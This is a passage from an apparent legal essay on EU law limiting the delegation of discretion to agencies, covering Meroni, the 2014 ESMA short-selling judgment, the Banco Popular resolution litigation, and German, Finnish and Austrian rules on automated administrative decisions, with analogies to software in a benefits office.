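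Advocate General Jääskinen disagreed with the Court over Article 114. In his view, ESMA's use of the power replaced a national authority's decision with an EU decision because the two disagreed, which did not harmonise anything (paragraph 52). He thought the right basis was Article 352, which covers action that the Treaties' aims require but for which they give no specific power (paragraph 54). Article 352 needs the agreement of every member state, so the UK could have vetoed the power. Pelkmans and Simoncini objected that a single government could then have blocked a remedy that the financial crisis had shown to be necessary. Marjosola (2014) also examined the Opinion critically while the case was pending.

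The judges also disagreed with the Advocate General on Article 291. He had proposed to treat ESMA's power as a kind of implementing power under that article, a "midway solution" between giving it to the Commission or Council and leaving it with the member states (paragraph 86). The judges placed the power outside both Articles 290 and 291, so the limits those articles set for the Commission do not directly apply to an agency in ESMA's position, and most of the limits come from *Meroni* instead.

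### From strict review to bounded discretion

The 1958 ruling allowed an institution to delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion. In 2014 the judges accepted that ESMA had some discretion, and Simoncini (2025) notes in *Eroding Meroni* that they even referred to its "margin of discretion" (paragraph 50 of the judgment). The test became whether criteria limited that discretion and whether a court could review its use.

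The wording of the test also changed. In *Meroni*, a delegated power had to allow "strict review in the light of objective criteria" set by the delegator, while ESMA's power had to be "amenable to judicial review in the light of the objectives" set by the delegator. The 2014 wording omits "strict" and replaces criteria with objectives, which give a judge much less to check against. For example, a formula for the scrap levy is a criterion, while a stable supply of scrap is an objective that many different levies would serve. The judges may not have meant much by the change, but it fits the result they reached.

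Repasi reduces the updated rule to two requirements. The recipient of the power must be an EU entity that the legislature created, and conditions and criteria must limit its discretion. An entity that meets both requirements can take individual decisions and make general rules.

This brings EU law closer to *Morton*, the Canadian salmon case, which required criteria and supervision. Under either ruling, a benefits office could in principle delegate part of the decision on waiving debts, provided it wrote down the limits on that choice. Repasi's first condition is harder to apply to software. The judges could rely on court review of ESMA because the Treaty lets claimants challenge an agency's acts by suing the agency itself. A claimant can't sue a program, so an office that uses one has to treat each result as its own act and defend it in court.

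### How tight the limits are

Much therefore depends on what counts as a limit. The table lists the limits the judges relied on and separates what an outsider could check from what ESMA still decides.

| Limit | What a judge can check | What ESMA still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to markets or to financial stability | Whether ESMA has evidence of one | Whether the evidence amounts to a threat |
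| Cross-border implications | Whether the trouble reaches a second country | Little, since trouble at a large bank usually does |
| No adequate national measure | Whether any national authority has acted | Whether its action was adequate |
| Effects on the threat, on arbitrage and on market efficiency | Whether ESMA considered each one | How much weight each one gets |
| Consulting the European Systemic Risk Board | Whether ESMA asked | Whether to follow the advice |
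| Notifying national authorities | When the notice went out | Whether to cut the 24 hours short in exceptional circumstances |
| Review every three months | The dates | Whether to renew, and how often |
| The Commission's power to specify criteria | Whether ESMA kept to them | As much as the Commission's wording leaves open |

The tight limits on ESMA are nearly all procedural. Anybody can check whether it consulted the Board or let an order lapse, and it needs no judgement to comply. The substantive limits leave it a lot of room. Article 28 does restrict ESMA by making it wait for national authorities to fail, but the harder cases are those where an authority has acted and ESMA thinks its action too weak.

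The requirement in the row on effects is looser than some accounts suggest. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014), ESMA must "ensure" that its orders create no risk of regulatory arbitrage. The article requires ESMA only to "take into account" the extent to which its orders avoid that risk, and the judgment, as quoted by Courthouse News, keeps the weaker wording. ESMA may therefore accept some arbitrage if it has considered it. Comparing harm to markets with benefit to stability also means weighing two conflicting public aims. In 1958 the judges treated reconciling such aims as the mark of real discretion, but here it is listed among the limits on discretion.

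The list in the press release omits ESMA's duty to publish its reasons and evidence. That duty is probably more useful to a trader who wants to sue than the consultation or notice requirements, because the trader would know what to challenge, which the Meroni companies did not.

### "Threat to financial stability"

All the other limits apply only after ESMA has found a threat, so the meaning of "threat" matters more than any of them. The Commission defined the term in Chapter IX (*Adverse events or developments pursuant to Article 30*) of a 2012 supplementary regulation, and the definition covers four situations.

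Two of the threats are fairly concrete but have little to do with short selling: serious damage to the physical structures of important institutions and systems, for instance in a terrorist attack, and serious disruption of payments between banks. Another is "the possibility of a default by any Member State". Read literally, this is nearly always present, since no government's debt is entirely free of risk.

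The remaining situation is a threat of serious financial, monetary or budgetary instability in a member state when this may seriously threaten the orderly functioning of markets or the stability of the system. This is circular, because it defines a threat to stability partly as a threat of instability. The same chapter gives national authorities a more useful item, "substantial selling pressures or unusual volatility" that sends the price of a bank's shares into a downward spiral. ESMA's list lacks this item, so an ordinary run on bank shares, the case Article 28 seems made for, has to qualify under the circular one.

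Suppose shares in three banks in two countries fall by 15% in a morning. One economist sees the start of a run, and another thinks the banks were overpriced and their prices are correcting. Both may have good evidence. ESMA has a margin of assessment in deciding which explanation is right, and then discretion over whether to order reporting, a ban or nothing. A judge could annul the order if ESMA got its facts wrong, skipped the consultation or gave no evidence. But, as with the plant variety office, the judge would be reluctant to overturn ESMA's choice between the two explanations.

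The legislature could have used a tighter criterion. Article 23 of the same regulation has national authorities consider a ban on short selling when a liquid share falls by 10% or more in a day. A clerk or a simple program could detect such a fall, and anyone could check the result. But a fixed threshold catches harmless falls and misses slow collapses, and it does not settle whether a ban is wise, which even Article 23 leaves to the authority. The legislature evidently wanted somebody to use judgement in a crisis, which is difficult to combine with a criterion that gives the same result whoever applies it.

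In *Morton* the judge objected that nobody had defined "low risk", and "threat" in Article 28 is not obviously clearer. The cases differ mostly in who applied the vague term and under what checks. The vet worked for the company that wanted to move the fish, and the minister could see the vet's reasoning only once the fish were in the sea. ESMA has no stake in the trades, publishes its reasons when it acts, and has to justify the order again after three months. If that is what saved Article 28, then an official who wants software to apply a vague standard should put less effort into perfecting the definition and more into deciding who runs the system, when its reasons are disclosed, and how soon its authority expires.

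### Emptied or adapted

Some lawyers thought the Court had weakened *Meroni* too much. Scholten, in *Limits of agencification in the European Union*, calls the Court's lenient approach "unfortunate". The ruling didn't make clear which powers an agency can have or push the legislature and the member states to settle the matter, so agencies will probably keep gaining powers while the gaps in their accountability remain. Marios Costa, of City Law School, argues that expertise can't justify letting an agency reconcile competing public interests, since the EU courts had already held in *Pfizer* that scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for public authority.

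On the other side, Pelkmans and Simoncini argued that the Court had adapted the *Meroni* doctrine to a changed Treaty while keeping its core requirement that the Council, the Parliament and the Commission set and control the essential policy. They saw no constitutional problem with the doctrine, but objected that governments and national regulators had used it since the mid-1990s as an excuse to shut down debate about whether a market needed a central agency. European Law Blog also approved of the ruling, and described the financial markets as the uncontrollable centre of power in this case.

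The appeal to the new Treaty is a good answer on *Romano* but a weaker one on *Meroni*. If people can challenge an agency's binding rules in court, agencies must be able to adopt such rules, but it doesn't follow that the rules may involve a lot of discretion. Whether the 2014 ruling is faithful to *Meroni* depends largely on the purpose of the 1958 ruling. Chamon thinks the judges wanted firms to be able to get decisions reviewed. On that reading, the 2014 judges were fairly faithful to it, because ESMA gives reasons and a court can review its decisions. If *Meroni* instead reserved the weighing of conflicting aims for the institutions that the Treaty names, court review does not solve the problem, and the critics have the stronger argument.

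The 2014 reasoning also draws on ESMA's expertise, although competence played no part in the 1958 ruling. The Court refers to that expertise in its answers on Articles 290, 291 and 114, but the passage applying *Meroni* does not depend on it. Later accounts combine these parts of the judgment. Simoncini, for example, summarises the position as allowing an agency some margin of discretion when its task demands a high degree of expertise. On that reading, an accurate AI system would have a better claim to discretion than an inaccurate one. If the *Meroni* passage is read separately, accuracy helps to explain why a legislature would want the system, but the limits on its discretion have to be just as good as those on a less accurate system.

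Simoncini has become more critical of the ruling since 2014. She still thinks responsibility does not really shift when an agency works within priorities the legislature has set. But she faults the Court for keeping the old division between political and technical tasks, because complex technical assessments "are not neutral" and may need value judgments. She wants the Court to drop the division and ask only whether the legislature had already made the policy choices. The same objection applies to a hardship score, which looks technical although somebody had to decide whether a cold flat counts as hardship.

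Commentators also disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The UK's barristers came from Brick Court Chambers, whose *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) notes that the Court "had to stress" how narrowly the regulation confined the power, so a power with looser limits might be unlawful. Repasi reads the judgment more broadly. The Article 28 power is a last resort, but he finds nothing in the reasoning that requires every delegated power to be one, as long as the legislature defines it clearly and precisely.

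### ESMA's use of the power

ESMA's best-known use of Article 28 came during the pandemic. On 16 March 2020, with share prices collapsing, it required investors to report net short positions to their national authority once they reached 0.1% of a company's share capital, down from 0.2%. ESMA renewed the order three times and let it lapse in March 2021. The Commission later made the lower threshold permanent.

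National authorities, including those of France, Italy and Spain, imposed the bans that spring. ESMA's role was to give an opinion on each ban. Article 27, as ESMA reproduces it, requires that opinion within 24 hours.

ESMA chose the milder of the two orders it could issue, a reporting duty. The three-month limit forced it to justify the measure again at each renewal, but the emergency measure still ran for a year. A Treaty institution made the permanent change, consistent with *Meroni*. Traders have little reason to challenge a reporting duty in court, so how closely a court would examine a finding of "threat" behind a ban remains largely untested.

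### Wider powers for ESMA

A law firm's note on Mondaq (2014) predicted the judgment could encourage the EU to transfer further powers to its agencies, and the EU has since done so. Advice from ESMA's stakeholder group (ESMA, 2026) lists some of the firms ESMA now supervises directly, including external reviewers of green bonds and companies that rate businesses' environmental and social records.

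In December 2025 the Commission proposed that ESMA also supervise the most significant trading venues, central counterparties (which stand between buyer and seller to protect each if the other fails) and central securities depositories (which hold shares and bonds), as well as crypto-asset service providers. ESMA would be able to demand information from them, inspect them and take supervisory measures.

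The Council's own lawyers raised the *Meroni* objection. *Some of ESMA's empowerments need further framing, legal service says* (Roux, 2026) reports that they advised in May 2026 that the package could respect the balance between the institutions if the legislature constrained ESMA's powers more, and that some of those powers should be "further framed". European Interest reports that in an earlier round of reform, the same legal service had cleared a plan for ESMA to make recommendations on how asset managers outsource their work. The recommendations did not bind national authorities, so they kept their discretion. The legal service had been more worried about letting ESMA supervise companies' share prospectuses directly. Simoncini doubts that it matters so much whether a measure is formally binding. An authority that departs from an EU agency's guidelines may have to justify itself, and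 the agency may publish the names of those that don't comply, so in practice few can ignore the guidelines.

Direct supervision is harder to justify under the 2014 test than the short-selling power was. A supervisor decides all year round which firms to inspect, how serious a weakness is and what to do about it. It can act without a prior threat or a failure by a national authority, and its measures do not lapse after three months. Several rows of the table therefore do not apply, and the legislature has to replace them with other limits. Repasi's reading allows it to do so. Brick Court's remark suggests that the judges would have to extend the ruling beyond the features that made Article 28 acceptable.

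Most of the political argument has instead been about whether supervision should move from the member states to the EU at all. The Czech and Italian lower houses objected to such a move, according to Mondaq's *Examining The June 2026 Rapporteur Reports On MISP*, while a draft report in the European Parliament would go further than the Commission and put every central counterparty and all 32 depositories under ESMA. On 9 October 2026 finance ministers agreed to move only the most significant cross-border counterparties and depositories, a compromise the Commission deplored, according to Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026).

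That compromise limits how many firms ESMA would supervise but does little to limit its discretion over each of them. Similarly, if a benefits office tests a program that decides hardship claims on one claimant in twenty, the program has as much say over that claimant as it would if it handled all twenty. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, the ministers also want a new full-time executive board at ESMA, with a chair and five independent members, to make decisions about the firms it supervises directly. The Council can begin talks with the Parliament once the Parliament has agreed its own position.

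## Banco Popular: whether technical and discretionary judgement can be separated

ESMA can restrict short selling on its own authority. A few months after a court ruling upheld that power, the EU legislature wrote rules for failing banks that divide the work between an agency, which adopts a plan for each bank, and the EU institutions, which must allow the plan before it takes effect. This arrangement assumes that the technical part of such a decision can be separated from the discretionary part. Banco Popular Español, the sixth largest banking group in Spain, was the first bank to go through the procedure. Its shareholders and creditors argued in court for years that the agency had in fact made the whole decision.

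### The sale

Ordinary insolvency is slow, and the insolvency of a large bank can frighten the customers of other banks. The alternative is *resolution*, in which a public authority takes charge of the failing bank, makes its shareholders bear the first losses and keeps essential services going, for instance by selling the bank to a stronger one. For the largest banks in the EU's banking union, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board runs this procedure under Regulation 806/2014.

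According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024), on an appeal by the shareholder Aeris Invest, Banco Popular's depositors had been withdrawing money since October 2016. In February 2017 the bank disclosed a loss of nearly €3.5 billion. It looked for a buyer in April but had no concrete bid by mid-May. On 23 May the Board hired the accountants Deloitte to value the bank, and on 3 June it told the Spanish resolution authority to approach five possible buyers. Two declined, and the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervised Banco Popular, excluded a third. On 5 June the bank asked twice for emergency cash and received some before the Bank of Spain said it could provide no more.

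On 6 June the ECB declared Banco Popular failing or likely to fail, and the bank's directors reached the same conclusion. Deloitte delivered a second valuation that day, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion and a range from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. One of the two remaining bidders withdrew. Bids were due by midnight, and at 3.12 a.m. on 7 June Banco Santander offered one euro.

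The Board then adopted its plan, called a resolution scheme. The scheme cancelled the existing shares, turned some of the bank's junior debt into new shares and transferred those to Santander for one euro. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banco Popular* (2025), Santander also has to answer claims that people had brought against Banco Popular before the resolution. The Commission approved the scheme less than an hour after the Board adopted it, according to Simoncini.

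### Who decides what

The Board may adopt a resolution scheme only if three conditions hold. The bank must be failing or likely to fail, which the ECB normally assesses. There must be no reasonable prospect that a private rescue or supervisory action would prevent the failure in time. Resolution must also be necessary in the public interest, meaning that it is needed for at least one of five objectives, is proportionate to it, and would serve those objectives better than ordinary insolvency. The objectives are to keep critical services running, avoid harm to financial stability, protect public funds, protect insured depositors and investors, and protect clients' money and assets. The regulation gives all five equal weight and leaves the Board to balance them case by case.

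If the conditions hold, the Board chooses the means. It can, for example, sell the bank or use a bail-in, which makes the bank's creditors absorb losses. In its December 2016 plan for Banco Popular, the Board preferred a bail-in, but six months later it chose a sale.

The scheme then goes to the Commission, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its "discretionary aspects". Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also ask the Council to object on the ground that the scheme is not in the public interest, or to rule on a material change in the amount the scheme takes from a common rescue fund. If the Commission or the Council objects, the Board has eight hours to change the scheme in line with their reasons. If the Council finds no public interest, the bank goes into ordinary insolvency under national law. A Commission representative attends the Board's meetings as a permanent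 observer and has access to all the documents.

The legislature designed this arrangement with *Meroni* in mind. It explained in the regulation's preamble that only EU institutions may establish resolution policy and that some discretion remains in every resolution scheme, so the Commission and the Council must take part in each one.

### An approval within the hour

The shareholders and creditors argued that the Board had made the decision and the Commission had rubber-stamped it. The Commission took only about an hour to approve the resolution of a large bank, though the regulation allowed a day.

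Still, the speed proves less than they hoped. The Commission could not have seen the scheme for the first time that morning and weighed it from scratch, but its officials could have followed the case since May and made up their minds before the scheme arrived. The bank had also run out of cash and needed a new owner before its branches opened, so even a conscientious approver would have hurried.

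The timing of the documents is better evidence. Deloitte's second valuation came on 6 June and the only bid came early the next morning, so nobody at the Commission could have considered either for long. Comparing the two takes minutes, because a bid of one euro is plainly higher than a valuation of minus €2 billion. Checking the valuation is much harder, because the regulation requires "prudent" assumptions about how many loans will go bad and how much they will lose. Different assumptions valued the bank at €1.3 billion, which would have meant that the shareholders had lost something substantial. An hour was enough to approve the price, but far too little to form an independent view of the valuation that justified it.

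The same reasoning applies in the earlier benefits office example. An official who takes ten seconds to approve a payment from the table may well have done all the job requires. If she takes ten seconds to approve a refusal to waive a debt, she cannot have read the claimant's letter in that time. Speed is good evidence that she skipped a step only if the step takes time and she could not have done it beforehand.

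### The General Court's division

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed all five actions against the resolution scheme on 1 June 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme*, 2022). According to Simoncini, the court reasoned that the Board's powers were technical and the Commission's were discretionary. The Commission could not rewrite the technical scheme, but the scheme had no legal effect until the Commission accepted that resolution was in the public interest. The Commission had also taken part in the Board's procedure, so it could make an informed assessment of the discretionary aspects. The judges therefore treated the Commission as the actual decision-maker.

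The Commission's approval gave few reasons of its own. The judges accepted its reference to the Board's reasons because the Commission had little time and did not need to repeat them. The shareholders were suspicious of the haste, but it also excused the Commission from giving reasons that might have addressed their suspicions.

Simoncini cites two scholars who objected to this. Chamon pointed out that the High Authority also had an observer with a veto on the boards of the Brussels agencies that ran the scrap scheme, and that this did not save the scheme in 1958. Filipe Brito Bastos objected to the borrowed reasons because a reader of the Commission's decision cannot tell whether the Commission exercised its discretion or merely validated the Board's choice. A proper statement of reasons would have helped to show which.

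Brito Bastos has the stronger point. Taking part in meetings gave the Commission the information it needed to decide, but an observer can have that information without thinking hard about it. Chamon's comparison is also damaging, though how damaging depends on how much the Commission could do beyond saying no.

Simoncini adds that the General Court contradicted itself. It held that people could challenge the Board's scheme without also challenging the Commission's approval. That gave claimants an extra route, but it implied that the Board had exercised its own power, including judging the public interest, even though the court had just called the Board's role technical.

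### The 2024 appeal

One of the five actions came from two foundations that had sued only the Board. Although they lost, the Commission appealed. MLex's *EU Commission appeals for EU court to throw out Banco Popular resolution* (2022) reports that the Commission wanted the judges to declare the action inadmissible. It was arguing, in effect, that anyone challenging the resolution should have sued the Commission itself, whereas in 1957 the High Authority had tried to shift responsibility to its agencies.

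The Court of Justice agreed in *Commission v SRB* (C-551/22 P) on 18 June 2024, sitting as a Grand Chamber, the larger panel it uses for important cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union published a digest of the judgment, and Simoncini gives the paragraph numbers of the main passages.

In paragraph 72, the judges clarified what counts as the wide discretion that an institution may not delegate. It concerns in particular "the fundamental issues of the policy area concerned", where someone has to reconcile objectives that sometimes conflict. The judges added that this applies whether the delegate issues general rules or decides individual cases, so a decision about a single bank can involve too much discretion to be delegated.

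The judges accepted that the Board has a "wide margin of discretion" over whether and how to resolve a bank, almost the same phrase used in 1958 to describe forbidden delegations. In paragraph 77, they found this discretion acceptable because objective criteria and conditions limit it, as in the short-selling case, and because the Commission and the Council take part before a scheme can enter into force.

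The judges also recalled that in 1958 the High Authority had kept only the power to refuse its approval, and that this was too little. The Commission has more power, because if it objects, the Board must change the scheme according to the Commission's reasons. The Commission can therefore replace the Board's assessment with its own. On paper, this largely answers Chamon. But in the early hours of 7 June 2017, with a single bidder and a bank out of cash, eight hours of redrafting would have been hard to ask for, and the power to substitute may have given the Commission little more than a veto.

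In paragraph 87, the Court of Justice rejects the General Court's division. The discretionary aspects of a scheme concern both whether the conditions for resolution are met and which tools to use, and they are "inextricably linked to the more technical aspects". The two therefore can't be separated to decide which act to challenge, at least when the Commission has endorsed the whole scheme. Only the Commission's approval had binding legal effect, so the foundations should have challenged that approval rather than the scheme, and the Commission must defend it in court.

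### How far "inextricably linked" reaches

In paragraph 87, the judges answer the procedural question of which act a claimant may challenge. They explicitly tie their conclusion to that question, so a lawyer who cites it as a general finding that technical and discretionary judgement cannot be separated goes beyond the text.

The rest of the judgment also depends on the distinction. The Commission may object only to a scheme's discretionary aspects, and the judges held that the regulation avoids a transfer of responsibility because the Commission or the Council makes the final assessment of those aspects. This makes sense only if those aspects can be identified.

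On the other hand, the statement that technical and discretionary judgement are linked describes how such decisions work, so it remains true when the question changes. In a valuation like Deloitte's, an accountant who chooses prudent assumptions about bad loans is also choosing which mistake to risk. If the value is too low, the shareholders lose money, and if it is too high, the buyer or the public bears the loss. Whoever accepts the figure also accepts that choice, even though the figure looks technical. A hardship score involves the same kind of choice, between collecting from people who cannot pay and letting off people who can.

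The best reading is probably that technical and discretionary judgement can be distinguished when describing a decision, but cannot be divided between different decision-makers. An office that bought a program to score hardship could not then tell a court that the supplier was responsible for the technical judgement.

A later case limits this further. In February 2018 the United States Treasury proposed to label the Latvian bank ABLV a money-laundering concern, and ABLV could no longer make payments in dollars. The ECB declared it failing, and the Board decided that resolution was not necessary in the public interest. ABLV argued that the Board had no power to decide this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the Grand Chamber rejected the argument on 11 December 2025 and held that the 2024 findings concern only resolution schemes. To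 refuse resolution, the Board need only find that the conditions are not met. It does not have to choose the resolution tools, which is the step that requires balancing competing objectives. The Single Resolution Board welcomed the confirmation that it can refuse resolution "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

So the judges did separate one part of the decision from another, and they left the first part to the agency. The separation is awkward because in 2024 they had counted the conditions for resolution among the discretionary aspects, and one of those conditions is the public interest. If the Board finds a public interest, the Council can overrule it. If the Board finds none, no institution has to approve that finding. One argument for the difference is that a refusal only leaves the bank to the insolvency law that applies anyway. But the same argument would let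 a program refuse debt waivers by itself while an official had to approve each grant, because a refusal only leaves the debt in place. Few claimants would agree that grants need an official's approval more than refusals do.

### Asking who takes responsibility

A lawyer might reply that courts can keep the rule on delegation without sorting tasks into technical and discretionary ones, by holding whoever adopts a decision responsible for every part of it, including the parts that an expert or a program prepared. The 2024 judgment comes close to this. Once the Commission approves a scheme, the law treats it as having endorsed the information and reasons in the scheme, so a shareholder who sues the Commission can challenge anything the Board wrote.

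That is an improvement on 1957, when the High Authority said that it could not explain its agencies' figures. But it does less for people who cannot bring a case. In 2022 the Board dealt with two Balkan subsidiaries of Russia's Sberbank, and in the litigation that followed the Court of Justice again held that nobody can challenge the Board's scheme itself. According to the headnote on Lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, it also held that the Commission's approval did not directly concern the applicant. So although the Commission took formal responsibility, this applicant could not hold it to account. *No Standing Without Direct Legal Effect* (Ganado Advocates, 2025) discusses the ruling.

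When people do get into court, judges review complex assessments lightly. Euronews (2023) reports that in November 2023 judges rejected complaints by Banco Popular's shareholders about their hearing and about a Deloitte report, which concluded that they would have done no better in insolvency. The judges asked whether the valuer had used a correct method and avoided "manifest errors". A body can pass that kind of review by adopting someone else's competent work without thinking about it.

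In 1958, the judges found a transfer of responsibility wherever the delegate's choices had replaced the delegator's. In effect, the shareholders accused the Commission of accepting the blame for choices it had never made. As evidence of what the Commission actually thought, the Court's digest cites a line in the Commission's decision that expressed "agreement" with the scheme and with the Board's reasons on the public interest.

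A stricter requirement from the General Court could fill the gap. EU judges leave complex scientific questions largely to the authority, but the authority must be able to show that it "actually exercised" its discretion and considered all the relevant circumstances. The General Court restated this in December 2025, in a case about the Commission's refusal to approve the chemical cyanamide for insecticides and veterinary hygiene products. If a court applied the requirement to the approval of 7 June 2017, one line stating agreement would be weak evidence that the Commission had exercised its discretion. Any record of what its observer had reported back during the previous two weeks would be much stronger evidence.

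Without that requirement, asking who takes responsibility does not help in choosing tasks for software. A program cannot be held responsible, so the office is responsible for the payment table, the debt waiver and the investigation queue alike. With the requirement, the cases differ. For a payment, there was no discretion to exercise, and the office need only produce the table. For a waiver, the office has to show that an official considered this claimant's circumstances, or that the director had decided in advance what counts as hardship and left room for exceptions.

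### Simoncini's proposal

Simoncini draws on the Banco Popular rulings in arguing that the division between technical and political tasks should be dropped. She thinks the *Meroni* doctrine was probably never suited to setting limits for agencies, and that these rulings have left two models in place. ESMA may act alone within set limits, while the Board needs the Commission to agree with its evaluations of a resolution scheme and take responsibility for them. The Court has not explained when each model applies. She expects the choice to depend on how much discretion a task involves, which is the question the *Meroni* doctrine already raised.

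She wants judges to look only at whether the legislature has made the policy choices. She also wants legislation to set out, for each procedure, how the agency and the institutions share responsibility and how people can hold them to account. She does not expect the principle of institutional balance to help much. Simoncini (2023) had already argued in *The separation of powers and the administrative branch in the European Union* that the principle has done nothing to make the EU's administration accountable.

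The banking regulation is a difficult case for the proposal because the legislature named five objectives, gave them equal weight and told the Board to balance them case by case. On a strict reading, the legislature has not made the policy choice because it didn't say which objectives should give way, so the Board has too much discretion. On a generous reading, naming the objectives is enough, but then almost any legislature could pass by listing its aims. Her test therefore needs to specify how detailed the priorities must be, a question similar to the one *Morton*, the Canadian salmon case, leaves open about a minister's criteria.

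Even so, her test is easier to apply than the division it would replace. Judges can read a statute and see what the legislature left open, but only an expert would notice the value judgement inside a valuation. In the benefits office, the payment table would pass the test and the debt waiver would be arguable, but a program could order the investigation queue only after someone with the authority to set its priorities had set them.

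## Laws that tie automation to the absence of discretion: Germany, Finland and Austria

In the Banco Popular cases, judges had to identify the discretion in a decision after the authorities had taken it. A legislature that wants to allow automated decisions has to specify in advance which ones may be automated. Germany did so in 2017 by making the absence of discretion a condition in its Administrative Procedure Act. Finland and Austria have since set different limits, while older statutes in the United Kingdom and Australia set none.

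### Section 35a and its two conditions

German lawyers began writing about the automation of administrative decisions in the late 1950s. *E-Government*, a German lecture paper, attributes this to offices starting to use mainframe computers for mass tasks. The general rule on automation did not take effect until 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling, who analyse it in detail.

Section 35a of the German *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, as reproduced by Lexmea, allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative act entirely on its own if a legal provision permits this and if there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a binding ruling in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for a fee. "Entirely" means that no person decides the case, so the section does not apply where an official has to release each decision.

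The need for a legal provision resembles the presumption behind the delegatus maxim. An office cannot start issuing automated decisions just because they would be convenient. The provision can be a regulation or a municipal by-law rather than an Act of parliament.

The condition about discretion applies to the power rather than the individual case, so if a statute says an authority "may" do something, a person has to decide even the obvious cases. The condition binds authorities more than the legislature, because special federal laws override the Administrative Procedure Act. Parliament could therefore pass an ordinary Act that lets software exercise a particular discretion, which the EU legislature could not do under *Meroni*.

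### A tax bill, a parking permit and an estate agent

Section 35a does not govern income tax, the usual example of a decision fit for software. Tax offices follow the Fiscal Code, which lets them assess tax by software alone unless something gives an official reason to handle the case, such as an entry in the free-text field of the return. The same rule in the benefits office would cover the claimant whose disabled brother has moved in, because the program would pass his case to an official as soon as he used the field.

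The Fiscal Code also lets tax offices use software to choose which returns officials should examine. Officials must check a random sample as well as the returns that the software flags, and they must be able to select others themselves. The tax authorities may keep the criteria secret if publishing them would endanger even-handed taxation. These rules allow the investigation queue to be largely automated. Section 35a would not have prevented other offices from doing the same, because adding someone's file to the queue is not an administrative act.

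The tax office may also waive a tax debt if collecting it would be unfair in the particular case. This is a discretionary power, much like the director's debt waiver. German benefits offices have their own rule, in the tenth book of the Social Code, and there too the only test is whether there is reason for an official to handle the case. The rule does not mention discretion. A German lawyer could well argue that the word "may" is always such a reason, but the wording does not settle it.

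A resident's parking permit fits section 35a better. Suppose a town gives a permit to everyone who is registered at an address in the zone and has a car registered in their own name. Software can check both conditions against the registers, and anyone who doubts the result can do the same. If a legal provision permits it, the town can fully automate the decision. A carer who lives elsewhere but visits her father every day does not qualify and has to ask for an exemption. Under the road traffic rules, the authority "may" grant exemptions in particular cases, which gives it discretion, so a person has to decide on her request.

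An estate agent's licence is harder to automate. The authority must refuse it if facts suggest that the applicant lacks the necessary reliability. Under the Trade Code, somebody convicted of fraud or theft in the past five years is unreliable "as a rule". A program could look up convictions, but it could not tell from them whether the applicant is an exception, and a clean record does not prove that he is reliable. German courts ask whether the overall impression of a trader's conduct gives grounds to expect that he will run the business properly.

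German judges use the term "margin of assessment" only where they accept the authority's judgement as final within limits, for instance on exam marks. They decide for themselves whether a trader is reliable, so strictly speaking the authority has no margin on that question, although it may appear to. Read literally, section 35a would therefore let a program judge reliability if some provision permitted it. German lawyers disagree about whether the section's bar on automation should extend to vague terms of this kind.

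The literal reading gives an odd result. In theory there is one right answer about whether each estate agent is reliable, but the only way to check the program's answer is for a judge to form a fresh opinion, so deciding the question is not execution. If the bar on automation does not cover reliability, a program may decide the application as long as a legal provision allows it.

German law also requires human judgement less consistently than section 35a suggests. If the authority does not decide on an estate agent's application within three months, the Trade Code treats the licence as granted, even though a program may not grant it. Amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act drawn up in 2026 reword the general rules on such deemed approvals and on electronic procedure, but do not alter the conditions in section 35a.

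### Finland: the official goes first

Finland added its rule to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, after the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration was deciding cases by software without a proper legal basis. Section 53e allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if, in the authority's advance assessment, nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official or another caseworker has already assessed the points that do.

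In the benefits office, a caseworker could read the claimant's letter, find that repayment would cause hardship and decide to waive half the debt. Software could then calculate the new balance, write the decision and send it without anyone approving it. In Germany a decision made this way would fall outside section 35a, because a person has decided the main point. The practical result may often be the same, but the Finnish rule is clearer about which part of the work the official must do.

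It also avoids the uncertainty in the Banco Popular cases about which body to sue, because in Finland the same authority is responsible for both the caseworker and the program. But one part of the decision can still undermine the other. If the caseworker refuses a waiver because she assumes the office will deduct €20 a month, and the program then applies its standard rate of €60, nobody has considered whether the claimant can manage with the larger deduction.

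The Finnish rule is looser than the German one in letting the authority itself judge which matters need case-by-case consideration. It is stricter about technology, because an automated decision must follow processing rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the applicable law. A program that applies a payment table qualifies, but a model that has learned from old files to score hardship does not, since nobody wrote the rules it follows. The person affected must normally also be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct the decision.

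### Austria: automation despite discretion

Until its 2026 reform, Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act required a person to approve every written decision, even those a computer produced in bulk. A decision without that approval did not legally exist.

The constitution was less demanding than the Act. The government's explanatory notes to its March 2026 draft, Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, set out the case law. In 1980 the Constitutional Court held that a computer's decision could count as the authority's own if the competent official approved the printout, or if the legally responsible decision-maker had approved the program and the program left the computer staff no room to decide anything. In 1987 the court added that a decision need not be traceable to a particular person's thoughts, but the authority must have a "determining influence" on the process and the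 document must show that a computer produced it. In 2006 the Administrative Court accepted that an outside contractor could do the programming on the authority's behalf.

The 1980 ruling draws an unusual line between execution and discretion. The staff who run the computer may only execute, and any choice must be in the program that the responsible official approved.

Austria's *Regierungsvorlage*, the bill the government sent to parliament in June 2026, builds on these rulings. Section 18a lets the highest authority in a field specify by regulation the matters in which software may issue written decisions alone. If that authority has not done so, the office that handles the matter may specify them itself. People still decide appeals and similar remedies. Each matter must be suitable for automation, given its facts, the legal questions it raises and the state of technology.

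An office that uses such a system must have sufficient technical understanding of it. The system must have been tested beforehand and the test documented. The office must also be able to intervene and must keep checking that the decisions are lawful. It must announce on its website which matters it automates, and the system may handle only proceedings that begin after the announcement. Each decision must carry a note that it is fully automated.

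The person affected can object within two weeks. The objection cancels the decision, and the new decision may not be fully automated. According to the notes to the March draft, the objector does not have to give reasons. The authority may also revoke or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months.

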